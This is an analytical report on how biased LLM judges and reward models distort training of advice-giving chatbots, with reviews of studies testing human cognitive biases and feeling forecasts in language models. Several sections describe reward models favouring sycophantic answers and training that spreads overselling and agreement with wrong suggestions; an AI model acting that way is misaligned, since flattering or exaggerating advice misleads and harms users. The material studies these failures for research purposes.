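With the independent bias, the judge overstates how good its choice is, but the user still gains only slightly less than the 1.58 she would have gained without any bias. With the large, negatively correlated bias, she would be better off with an answer picked at random. She could not tell this from the judge's scores, because they rise even more than with the independent bias.

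If the noise is independent, Cov(h, score) equals Var(h) + Cov(h, b). Selection therefore lowers h only when the bias b falls by more than one point, on average, for each point that h rises. This can't happen if b varies less than h. With a correlation of −0.8, it requires the SD of b to be more than 1.25 times that of h. Overselling could produce this pattern, because the more an answer exaggerates, the worse the purchase it leads to and the more a judge that believes it overrates the advice. A mild tendency to overrate 8K would more likely be harmless.

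### From choosing an answer to training a model

In the idealised version, training with a reward model multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here β is the strength of training. Shapira and colleagues show that the average of a trait then changes in proportion to its covariance with that multiplier. If h and the score are jointly normal, average h changes by β × Cov(h, score). In the harmful case, later satisfaction falls by 0.6 for each unit of β. Keeping the best of 16 answers has the same effect as a β of about 1.2, and stronger training lowers satisfaction further.

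Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect for sycophancy. They wrote prompts in which a user states a false belief, generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. This supports the covariance argument, although the experiment did not involve predictions of satisfaction.

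A trait can spread even when the reward is correct. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a single training step changes the average level of a fixed trait by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which each answer's probability changed. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they rewarded answers only for quality. A trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative.

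They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being right. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, five of nine training runs produced a model that also followed almost every wrong suggestion. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model did not learn this habit. By the same logic, a judge that scored later satisfaction perfectly could still make overselling more common if the model's best answers also happened to be its most enthusiastic.

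How fast a habit spreads also depends on how common it is at the start. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers 318 training runs, a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage under the reward together predict its growth better than frequency alone. In the report's formula, each batch pushes the chatbot towards a behaviour in proportion to the share of answers that show it times their average advantage. At the same average advantage, a chatbot that oversells in 20% of its answers is pushed towards overselling twenty times as strongly as one that oversells in 1%. A judge's error may therefore matter most where it favours something the chatbot already does. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

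### Why more judges may not help

Developers often average several judges to cancel out their mistakes. That works for errors the judges make independently. If k judges have errors with the same SD, σ, and an average correlation ρ between any two of them, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

Adding judges shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves ρσ² unchanged. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), which cannot exceed 1/ρ.

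In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap.

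Newer models are more accurate but share more of their remaining errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges made from five small open models with two prompts each, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better answer 91–93% of the time on a standard set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Judges evidently aren't independent just because different companies built them. Hossain and colleagues also trained three small open models as judges with reinforcement learning, and the correlation fell from 0.17 to 0.15. This is weak evidence against preference training as the sole source of shared errors, because the experiment was far smaller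 than a company's full training.

In these figures, a verdict is an error if it differs from a reference label, which in Kohli's study was the majority view of 100 people. The figures therefore can't reveal a forecasting error that the judges share with people.

Averaging can make a shared bias more harmful. Suppose 100 judges with the same b but independent noise score the answers in the harmful case above. Averaging their scores cuts the noise from an SD of 0.5 to 0.05. Choosing the best of 16 then lowers later satisfaction by 0.79, compared with 0.74 for a single judge, because the single judge's noise sometimes leads to a better answer by accident.

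### What the model leaves out

Joint normality rules out some realistic cases, such as one where overselling answers consist of nine mild exaggerations for every blatant lie. The overselling answers score slightly lower on average than the sober ones, so extremely light training makes overselling rarer. Harder training nearly eliminates the lie but makes the exaggerations more common. If half the answers oversell at the start, the share rises to about 57% at β = 1. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only the first few steps of training, would expect overselling to decline.

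The formulas also describe only one batch of answers at a time. Training changes which answers the model gives, and this changes the covariance between satisfaction and score. Soubki and colleagues present their equation as a way to account for past changes, and say that forecasting a whole training run would require further assumptions. A chatbot may also start giving kinds of answers that were rare or absent at first, and nobody has measured the judge's bias on those.

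This model gives each answer a single h, but the same recommendation can delight one buyer and annoy another. A judge that overrates 8K for people who watch the news and underrates it for film lovers could have no average bias and still give both groups worse advice.

Finally, the judge stays the same throughout. In practice, a model that has learned from a judge's verdicts may go on to judge its successor, as when Claude ranks responses that Anthropic can use to train later versions. The judge's bias may then grow, shrink or change direction from one generation to the next, depending on how much new human data and how many reports of real outcomes are added to the training.

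## Human bias experiments repeated on language models

The damage described so far can only happen if a judge makes the same error people do. Researchers have looked for human errors in language models by giving the models experiments that psychologists and economists designed for people, an approach known as machine psychology.

Binz and Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3 short written scenarios and found similarities to human behaviour, as *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) recounts. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) reported that humanlike reasoning errors had emerged in large language models and then disappeared in ChatGPT. *Machine Psychology* (2023) gave the approach its name. Newer models have since replaced all of these models, but the disappearance of a bias between releases is a good reason to report the model and date with every result.

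### How a replication works

Most tests compare a model's answers to two prompts that differ only in the element that should cause the bias. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues built 30,000 such tests, covering 30 biases, for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). In one test of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, the model plays a marketing manager setting a budget for promoting a new telephone service. The control prompt asks what share to allocate, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The model answers the two prompts in separate calls, so neither answer can influence the other.

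A formula turns the two answers into a score between −1 and 1:

score = k × (|d₁| − |d₂|) / max(|d₁|, |d₂|)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances of the control and treatment answers from a reference value, and k is a constant the designers choose. If the reference is the anchor, 87, and k is 1, a model that answers 40% without the anchor and 60% with it has distances of 47 and 27, so it scores 20/47, or 0.43. A model that answers 80% and then 90% has distances of 7 and 3 and scores 0.57, although its answer moved half as far. A score like this is better for detecting a bias than for measuring its size. Malberg and colleagues detected each of the 30 biases in at least some of the 20 models they tested.

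To find out whether a model has inherited or amplified an error, a researcher has to compare it with people who took the same test. Studies often do this with a standardised effect size:

effect size = (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / standard deviation of the answers

The standard deviation in a human experiment reflects real differences between participants, but researchers testing a model have to create those differences. Some rely on the randomness in how a model picks its words. For *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked each model every question 100 times and counted each run as one participant. Others give each run a persona, a short description of a participant's age, politics and other traits.

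A model given a persona to stand in for survey participants should make the mistakes those participants would make, but the same mistakes would be a problem in a judge scoring advice. A model that can imitate a biased shopper on request may not share that bias when it gives its own opinion, so results from personas don't automatically apply to judges. Persona results are most relevant to set-ups like that of Liang and colleagues, who had their judge play a customer.

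### What can spoil it

Famous bias experiments appear in many textbooks, so a model may have memorised the questions, the usual human answers and the correct answers. Memorisation can make a model look more or less biased than it would on an unfamiliar problem.

Bini and colleagues gave their models a summary of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 paper on how people misjudge gambles, and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. On three questions about those mistakes, rational answers fell by about 29% and humanlike answers rose by about 20%. A developer who tried to correct a judge by adding a summary of the impact bias literature to its instructions would therefore need to check that this didn't increase the judge's errors.

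Writing new test items reduces the problem. Malberg and colleagues had GPT-4o fill in the details of each situation, although a model might still recognise the form of an anchoring question. Experiments whose results appeared after a model's training data ended are a stronger check, because the model cannot have read them.

Small changes in wording can also affect the answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that some earlier findings about models' morals did not hold up, because how those studies presented the options had influenced the results. An evaluator can reduce this risk by running every item with the options in both orders and under several labels.

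The third problem is that a hundred runs of one model may differ from one another far less than a hundred people do. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought* found this when it gave a GPT-3.5 model experiments from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated psychology studies on people. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had models simulate the participants in four classic experiments. Recent models reproduced the human findings in three. The fourth tested the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of many people's rough guesses to average out close to the truth. In that experiment, some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, simulated people whose guesses were too accurate.

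More capable models won't necessarily fix this. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) cites work in which agents with stronger reasoning made decisions closer to the theoretical optimum than to what people had chosen. Imitating particular individuals is even harder. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which digital twins, models set up to answer as a specific person would, do not yet reproduce that person's views.

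Too little variation in a model's answers can make a bias look amplified when it isn't. Suppose people's average rating on a 7-point scale is 4.0 in the control condition and 4.5 in the treatment condition, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Their effect size is 0.33. If a model gives the same two averages but its answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, its effect size is 1.0. That is three times as large, even though the treatment moved both the people's and the model's average by half a point. A forecasting error is measured in points, so a judge with this pattern would make the same error as people, at the same size.

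### Large comparisons with human results

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, is the largest test of whether a model can predict experimental results. It covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 received descriptions of hypothetical respondents and the text shown in each condition, and estimated how the respondents would answer. The predicted effect was the difference between the average estimated answers in two conditions. In the working paper, these predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as good as those of human forecasters.

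The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies not published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't account for it. The correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, but about as high as those of expert forecasters.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that its estimates were around twice the real ones. Doubling every difference would not by itself change a judge's rankings, but with a correlation of 0.85, some rankings could still be wrong. GPT-4 was also predicting averages over large samples, which is easier than predicting how one user will feel about one piece of advice.

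*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Each model reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects, but fewer on topics such as race, gender and ethics. Effect sizes matched less well. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such comparisons, puts the correlation between model and human effect sizes at roughly 0.5.

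The models' effects were also two to three times as large as the human ones, measured by Fisher's z, a rescaled correlation. Low variation in the models' answers could account for much of that. In the example with the half-point shift, the model's z would be 2.9 times the human one if the two conditions had equal numbers of participants, even though both shifts are half a point. Cui and colleagues report narrower confidence intervals for the models than for people, which fits this explanation, but they also warn that the models may overestimate real effects.

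The models produced a statistically significant effect in 68–83% of cases where the original study had found none. Some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. Even so, a researcher who finds a significant bias in a model can't assume that people have it too.

Interactions, in which an effect is stronger for some people or in some conditions than in others, were harder to reproduce. Cui and colleagues' models reproduced 46–63% of them. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which tested 133 findings about the effects of media, reproduced 76% of main effects but only 27% of interactions. According to the paper, interactions also replicate poorly in human studies. Interactions matter for a judge because good advice often depends on them. For example, 8K pleases film lovers more than people who watch the news, and a judge that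 misses this interaction will give both groups the same recommendation.

### A stronger bias than people's

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from doing nothing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that language models have a stronger omission bias than people. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the first study compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a moral rule conflicted with the greater good, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than the participants. When self-interest conflicted with the greater good, the models were more altruistic than the participants, so they did not exaggerate every human tendency.

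A second study, with 490 people, found the stronger omission bias again and also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no". If a question asks whether to act, "no" means doing nothing, so a model that tends to answer "no" will appear to have an omission bias. The two tendencies can be separated by asking each question in two versions, one where "no" means inaction and one where it means action. For example, a model might choose inaction 80% of the time in the first version and 60% in the second. The average is 70%, which is 20 points above an even split. The tendency to answer "no" can't explain those 20 points, because it raises the rate of inaction by 10 points in the first version and lowers it by 10 in the second.

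PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models still had both biases in more natural dilemmas, while the human participants had neither. "Amplified" therefore describes the results only for the first set of dilemmas. In the natural ones, the models are unlikely to have copied these errors from how people decide such cases.

The same bias could appear in ratings of advice and look like a forecasting error. A judge might rate advice to stay in a secure job higher because it overestimates how much a failed move would hurt, or because it is biased against recommending action. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator could ask the judge to predict the user's satisfaction after each outcome, or test a case in which doing nothing is the option that could end painfully.

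Language models can also amplify human biases outside moral questions. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that GPT-4o was more biased than human participants when judging people's competence from their faces. The difference remained when the model rated faces on a 9-point scale instead of choosing between two. However, the instructions told the model to rely on its instincts when unsure, which may have strengthened the bias.

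### Human preferences, rational beliefs

Bini and colleagues tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on 16 questions, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. In one preference question, taken from Kahneman and Tversky, a participant is given $1,000 and chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000. The participant is then given $2,000 instead and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both choices are between ending with $1,500 for certain and having an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount when the choice is about gains and gamble when it is about losses, which is inconsistent under standard economic theory.

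The belief questions have answers that follow from probability theory. One tests the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. The table gives the number of questions on which each of the four large models gave the humanlike or rational answer in most of its runs:

| Model | Humanlike on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
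| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Among older models, by contrast, Claude 2 gave humanlike answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro got only two belief questions right. As models improved, their beliefs became more accurate and their preferences more humanlike. Bini and colleagues suggest that RLHF may explain the humanlike preferences and that more data and computing power may explain the better beliefs, but they did not test either idea.

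In another task, a model predicted future values from a chart of 40 past ones. Each value was a fixed fraction ρ of the previous one, plus a random shock. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast for the next value is 10, and the best forecast five steps ahead is almost zero. Someone who thought ρ was 0.6 would predict 30 for the next value and about 4 for the fifth. People make this kind of mistake, expecting the present level to last longer than it will, especially when it fades quickly.

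GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the true ρ when they predicted one step ahead, but overestimated it five steps ahead, as people do. Three smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) overestimated it even one step ahead. Telling the large models more about how the series worked made their one-step forecasts worse, although the same information had made no difference to people.

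This error resembles the one people make when they expect their current feelings to fade more slowly than they do. The resemblance is loose, because a chart of random numbers is unrelated to how someone adapts to a new television. But it suggests that a judge could accurately predict a user's satisfaction tomorrow and still be wrong about her satisfaction in a year, so a test should use the time span that matters.

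It's hard to say which half of the split a satisfaction forecast belongs to. It is a belief, but one about someone's future preferences, and no formula gives the right answer. A model that is good at probability could still assume that the buyer will value 8K next month as much as buyers in the shop say they do.

Instructions had small effects. Telling the models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by 4.3% on preferences and 3.3% on beliefs. Telling them to think like an ordinary retail investor lowered it by 3.9% on preferences and made no clear difference on beliefs. Telling a judge to imagine being the customer might therefore make its preferences slightly more like a human's, including the mistakes.

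### The same choices for different reasons

A model can make the same choice as a person without weighing the options the same way. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested this with 12 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro. The models chose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Some prompts described the purchase as routine, and others as a treat, for instance because the buyer had just earned a small reward.

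According to the theory they tested, a person values each version as

value = a × quality − b × price

where a and b are the weights she gives to quality and price. Thinking of jam as a luxury raises a relative to b, so she becomes more willing to pay for the better jar. The theory therefore makes two predictions. She should choose the premium jam more often, and her choice should depend more on differences in quality and less on differences in price.

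The first prediction held for every model. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt described a treat. To test the second prediction, Sun and colleagues varied the premium product's price and quality and measured how much weight a model gave to each. They could do this for ten of the models with five kinds of cue, 50 combinations in all. Both weights moved as the theory predicts for people in 26% of combinations, only one did in 62%, and neither did in 12%. If each weight had moved in a random direction, both would have matched the theory in about 25% of combinations.

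All of the models preferred lower prices and higher quality, and the estimates of how much weight they gave each were precise, so they weren't choosing at random. Cues also had the most effect on products that could be either a treat or a necessity, as the theory predicts. But Sun and colleagues compared the models with a theory and with earlier human studies, without giving people the same questions, so some of the mismatch could come from the theory or from differences in the questions.

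A judge that makes the same choice as a person for different reasons may disagree with her when conditions change. Suppose the television buyer has a gift card, and she and the judge both prefer option A, at $1,860, to option C. If the card makes her care less about price, she may still want A at $2,000. But the judge might choose either option at that price if it preferred A only because the word "gift" made expensive products seem fitting. Testing one set of prices wouldn't reveal this difference, so an evaluator should vary the prices and check that the judge and the buyer switch options at about the same price.

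When Sun and colleagues let four Qwen 3 models reason before choosing, the effect of contextual cues did not shrink, and for two of the models it grew. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the cues either. The largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest.

### When the human error is missing

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found a model that lacked a human bias altogether. In the original experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Nearly half of them also saw a label with an AI system's assessment of each headline. The researchers gave three models the headlines, any labels and a description of each participant, then ran the same statistical tests on the models' ratings as on the people's.

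| | Own side's headlines minus other side's (points) | Effect of the label (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.002 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 0 | 0.168 |

Partial η² is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the label explains once other factors are set aside. People rated headlines that suited their own politics about half a point higher than those that suited the other side. GPT-5.2 came close to the human result on both measures. Llama 3.2 3B had no political bias, but the label affected its ratings far more than it affected people's.

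The Llama model was instructed to answer as a person with particular political views and probably failed to use those instructions, so its lack of bias should not be called impartiality. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ten rational answers in the study by Bini and colleagues are better evidence that a bias is absent, because the model had to work with the facts in each question to answer correctly. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would show no bias towards 8K but would be useless, so an evaluator who finds no human error in a judge should also check that its scores respond to the facts that ought to matter.

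### Where the biases come from

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it on examples of instructions with good responses, called instruction tuning, before any training on preference verdicts. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared the first two stages by swapping the instruction data of two models.

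OLMo-7B and T5-11B have different pretraining and came with different instruction data. The researchers trained copies of each model on each set of instruction data, with three random seeds per combination, which made 12 models. They scored each one on 32 biases, using the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues for 30 of them. If instruction data caused the biases, models trained on the same instruction data should have similar scores. If pretraining caused them, scores should be similar among the OLMo models and among the T5 models, regardless of instruction data.

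Pretraining mattered more than instruction data. The researchers measured how distinct the groups of models were with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for more distinct groups. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had tuned showed the same pattern. Still, 0.104 is a low score, meaning the groups overlapped a good deal, and some biases changed considerably with the random seed alone.

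The biases often didn't appear until instruction tuning. For example, belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, T5's score went from −0.03 before tuning to 0.50 after it, while OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most models still leaned the same way as their own family. Pretraining seems to have set the direction of each model's bias, and tuning made it visible. This fits a 2024 study by Itzhak and others, which found that instruction-tuned models were often more biased than the models they came from.

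That is a problem for the simplest test of an error's origin, which is to look for the error in a copy of the judge from before preference training. Even if a copy that has had only pretraining doesn't show the error, the error could still come from the pretraining text. Itzhak and colleagues swapped the later training data between two models, which is more informative because it shows whether the error follows the data or stays with the model.

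Their experiment did not include preference verdicts, so it can't show how much of a judge's bias comes from raters who chose between answers too early. For now, the closest evidence comes from tests of predicted feelings and of optimism in base models, which have had only pretraining.

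## Tests of how models predict feelings and life satisfaction

To score advice by how satisfied it will leave someone, a judge has to predict how an outcome will make that person feel. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, measured how ten language models do this for small sums of money. They tested one base model in February 2026 and nine post-trained models, which developers had trained further after pretraining, in June.

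The prompt tells the model that it is about to pick one of two shapes at random. For example, it wins £5 if it picks the correct shape and nothing otherwise. The model then rates how it will feel if it wins the £5, from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). Other prompts change the amount, from £0.20 to £12, or turn the win into a loss. Each post-trained model did the task 30 times. Every rating came from a separate prompt, so the model couldn't see its other answers.

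### How much the amount matters

Marks and Vollberg fitted a curve to each model's ratings:

rating of winning £x = β_gain × x^ρ_gain

rating of losing £x = −β_loss × x^ρ_loss

Here β is the strength of the rating at £1, and the exponent ρ sets how quickly the rating grows with the amount. If ρ is 1, winning £10 gets ten times the rating of winning £1. If ρ is 0.5, it gets about three times, and if ρ is 0, the amount makes no difference.

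For the nine post-trained models, the exponents ran from 0.01 to 0.37, so the amount hardly mattered. These are the ratings that the fitted curves give for four of them:

| Model | Win £1 | Win £5 | Lose £1 | Lose £5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 26 | −17 | −21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38 | 48 | −13 | −24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 23 | −13 | −20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 | 32 | −23 | −30 |

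Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more strongly below about £2 and gains more strongly above that. Some of the flatness may come from the rating scale. GPT-4o mini rated a £1 win about 48 out of 50, which left almost no room to rate larger wins higher. Marks and Vollberg have not repeated the test on a scale without limits.

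In studies of the gambles people choose, the usual exponent is about 0.88 and people usually give losses about twice the weight of gains, but choices can differ from feelings. A closer comparison is *Models of Affective Decision Making* (Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues, 2016), whose task Marks and Vollberg adapted. Its 56 volunteers played for real money over the same range of amounts. In some rounds they rated how they expected to feel, and in others how they felt after winning or losing. The exponent was 0.51 for expected feelings and 0.43 for experienced ones, and gains and losses affected feelings equally strongly. The models' emphasis on gains therefore differs from both people's choices and their feelings, but the models' exponents are closer to these two than to 0.88.

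Charpentier and colleagues also measured a forecasting error, since the same people rated both their expected and actual feelings. With their average parameters, people overestimated the effect of £1 on their feelings by about 5% and the effect of £12 by about 30%, so they expected the amount to matter more than it did. The models' exponents are lower even than the one for people's actual feelings, but this doesn't establish that the models underestimate how much the amount matters, because the volunteers rated one amount after another and could remember their earlier ratings.

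### The same amounts in one list

Marks and Vollberg tested two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, in two further ways. In one, each new prompt included the model's earlier answers. In the other, a single prompt listed all 40 wins and losses and asked for a rating of each. The table shows how much stronger the rating of £10 was than that of £1, with both models' gains and losses in each range:

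| | Exponent | £10 compared with £1 |
|---|---|---|
| People, expected feelings | 0.51 | 3.3 times |
| People, experienced feelings | 0.43 | 2.7 times |
| Models, each amount alone | 0.16–0.20 | 1.4–1.6 times |
| Models, earlier answers in view | 0.34–0.56 | 2.2–3.6 times |
| Models, all amounts in one list | 0.87–0.98 | 7.4–9.5 times |

When the models could see their earlier answers, which is the closest match to the human procedure, they were on average about as sensitive to the amount as people are. Runs varied a lot, with some giving answers nearly proportional to the amount and others giving almost the same answer for every amount. Still, the apparent inverted error depends on asking about each amount in isolation.

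The near-proportional ratings in the list should also be read with caution. In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5 nano gave the amount, rounded to a whole number, as its rating, such as 12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. Marks and Vollberg count these as legitimate ratings, but a model could produce them without predicting anyone's feelings.

Kimi K2.5's ratings are better evidence that a model compares amounts with one another. When it rated each amount alone, its curve put a win of £1 at about 18 and a win of £12 at about 30. When the amounts appeared in a list, the same wins came out at about 5 and 50. The largest win on the list was at the top of the scale, even though the prompt had told the model to treat every trial as independent. A list that went up to £1,000 would presumably have lowered the rating for £12, but nobody has tried this.

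The list also removed the emphasis on gains in GPT-5 nano and slightly reversed it in Kimi K2.5. A second study, in which the models rated percentage changes in the price of a share they might own, gave similar results. The exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 for changes rated alone and 0.98 or 0.99 for changes in a list. The emphasis on gains was clear only for changes rated alone.

### What a judge might do with such ratings

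Marks and Vollberg asked each model how *it* would feel, because the human studies they compare it with also used the first person. A judge has to predict how a user will feel, and a model might give quite different ratings when asked about somebody else. They say this still needs to be tested, so what follows about judges is inference.

Scoring one answer at a time resembles the separate prompts. Choosing between two answers is a little like the list, although two answers offer much less to compare than 40 outcomes. If the same pattern holds, a judge scoring answers one at a time could give nearly equal marks to advice that saves the user £1 and advice that saves her £10. A judge comparing the two could overstate the difference, much as people do in joint evaluation. The difference in people's actual feelings falls somewhere between these judgments, so comparing answers wouldn't necessarily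 produce a better forecast.

A flat curve still ranks single outcomes correctly, since £10 scores higher than £1, but it can mislead a judge when an answer has several consequences. Suppose some advice gains the user £1 and costs her £5. A judge that added up Gemini 3 Flash's separate ratings would get 38 − 24 = +14, a positive score for advice that leaves her £4 worse off. On the human curve for expected feelings, the loss counts about 2.3 times as much as the gain, so the total is negative.

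Gemini 3 Flash did not choose this way in a second task, in which the models considered gains and losses together and chose between a gamble and a sure amount. Gemini 3 Flash took 97% of the gambles worth more on average than the sure amount and 6% of those worth less. Across the nine models, losses carried 0.88 to 1.59 times the weight of gains in these choices, and the strong emphasis on gains largely disappeared.

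The models' own ratings also didn't reliably explain their choices better than the sums of money did. One model, Kimi K2.5, looked like an exception when it could see its earlier ratings, but differences between its runs could explain that result. By contrast, feelings predicted choices better than money did among the volunteers Charpentier and colleagues tested. An evaluator who asks a judge for its forecast can't assume that the judge's verdict uses that forecast, so the evaluator should collect both.

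### An error from text that people don't make

The base model's ratings, from Llama 3.1 405B, also barely changed with the amount. Its exponent was about 0.07, and on its average curve winning £5 was rated 41 and losing £5 was rated −32. The model had no instruction tuning or preference training, so neither is necessary for the pattern. This evidence is preliminary because the prompt was worded slightly differently and the provider withdrew the model before the main tests, so nobody can rerun the test there.

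Marks and Vollberg suggest that the emphasis on gains comes from ordinary language, in which positive words are more common than negative ones. A model that learns how good or bad outcomes are from the way people write about them could pick up this imbalance. Testing this idea would require comparing the ratings with the model's training text, which they have not done.

If they are right, the error would come from human data but would not be a human forecasting error. The volunteers correctly expected equal gains and losses to affect them equally. So an evaluator who traced a judge's mistake to its training text would still have to check whether people make the same mistake.

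### Mood ratings in older OpenAI models

*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a positive tilt. The researchers had four OpenAI models released between 2023 and 2025 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) play a gambling game 30 times each, and compared the results with those of 747 people from an earlier study. Each game had 90 rounds, and players rated their current happiness from 0 to 100 every two or three rounds.

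The analysis splits each happiness rating into a baseline and the fading effects of past rounds:

happiness now = baseline + the sum of γ^k × the effect of the round k rounds ago

The effect of a round depends on what the player won or lost and how that compared with what they could have expected. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how long the effect lasts. After five rounds, 3% of the effect remains if γ is 0.5, and 33% remains if γ is 0.8.

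All four models had a higher baseline than people, and newer models were no closer to people than older ones. A higher baseline doesn't necessarily harm a judge's rankings, but it would matter to a developer who read the scores as estimates of how satisfied users will be.

The difference in γ could be more harmful. It was similar to the human value in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but higher in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so a win or a loss affected those two models' ratings for longer than it affected people's. A judge that carried this over to its forecasts for users would show a form of impact bias. But the models were reporting a current mood, not predicting a future one. They also worked from a written record of the game, and a model that uses long texts better might give more weight to early rounds for that reason alone.

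The models' choices in the game changed a great deal between releases. GPT-3.5 gave losses 2.72 times the weight of gains, while GPT-4.1 gave them 0.57 times. The weights for GPT-4 and GPT-4o were close to people's. In Marks and Vollberg's choice task, which used different gambles, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano gave losses and gains almost equal weight.

A judge might also pick up optimism from the conversation it reads. Tai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reinforce Positivity Bias Toward Personal Future in Humans*, found that 60 people tended to be positive about events in their own futures, and that three language models matched the emotional tone of prompts in their replies. The study did not examine scores given by models, but if judges respond to tone in the same way, an excited buyer could raise the judge's forecast just by sounding excited, regardless of what the judge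 had learned in training.

### Predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries

The tests so far concern small, brief outcomes, but much of the advice people ask for is about work, health or money over years. The nearest evidence on such long-term outcomes comes from *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, by Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025). They selected 1,000 people from each of 64 countries who had answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They wrote a profile of each person from up to 46 survey answers, including age, income, health, religion and trust in government. Four models used the profiles to predict each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

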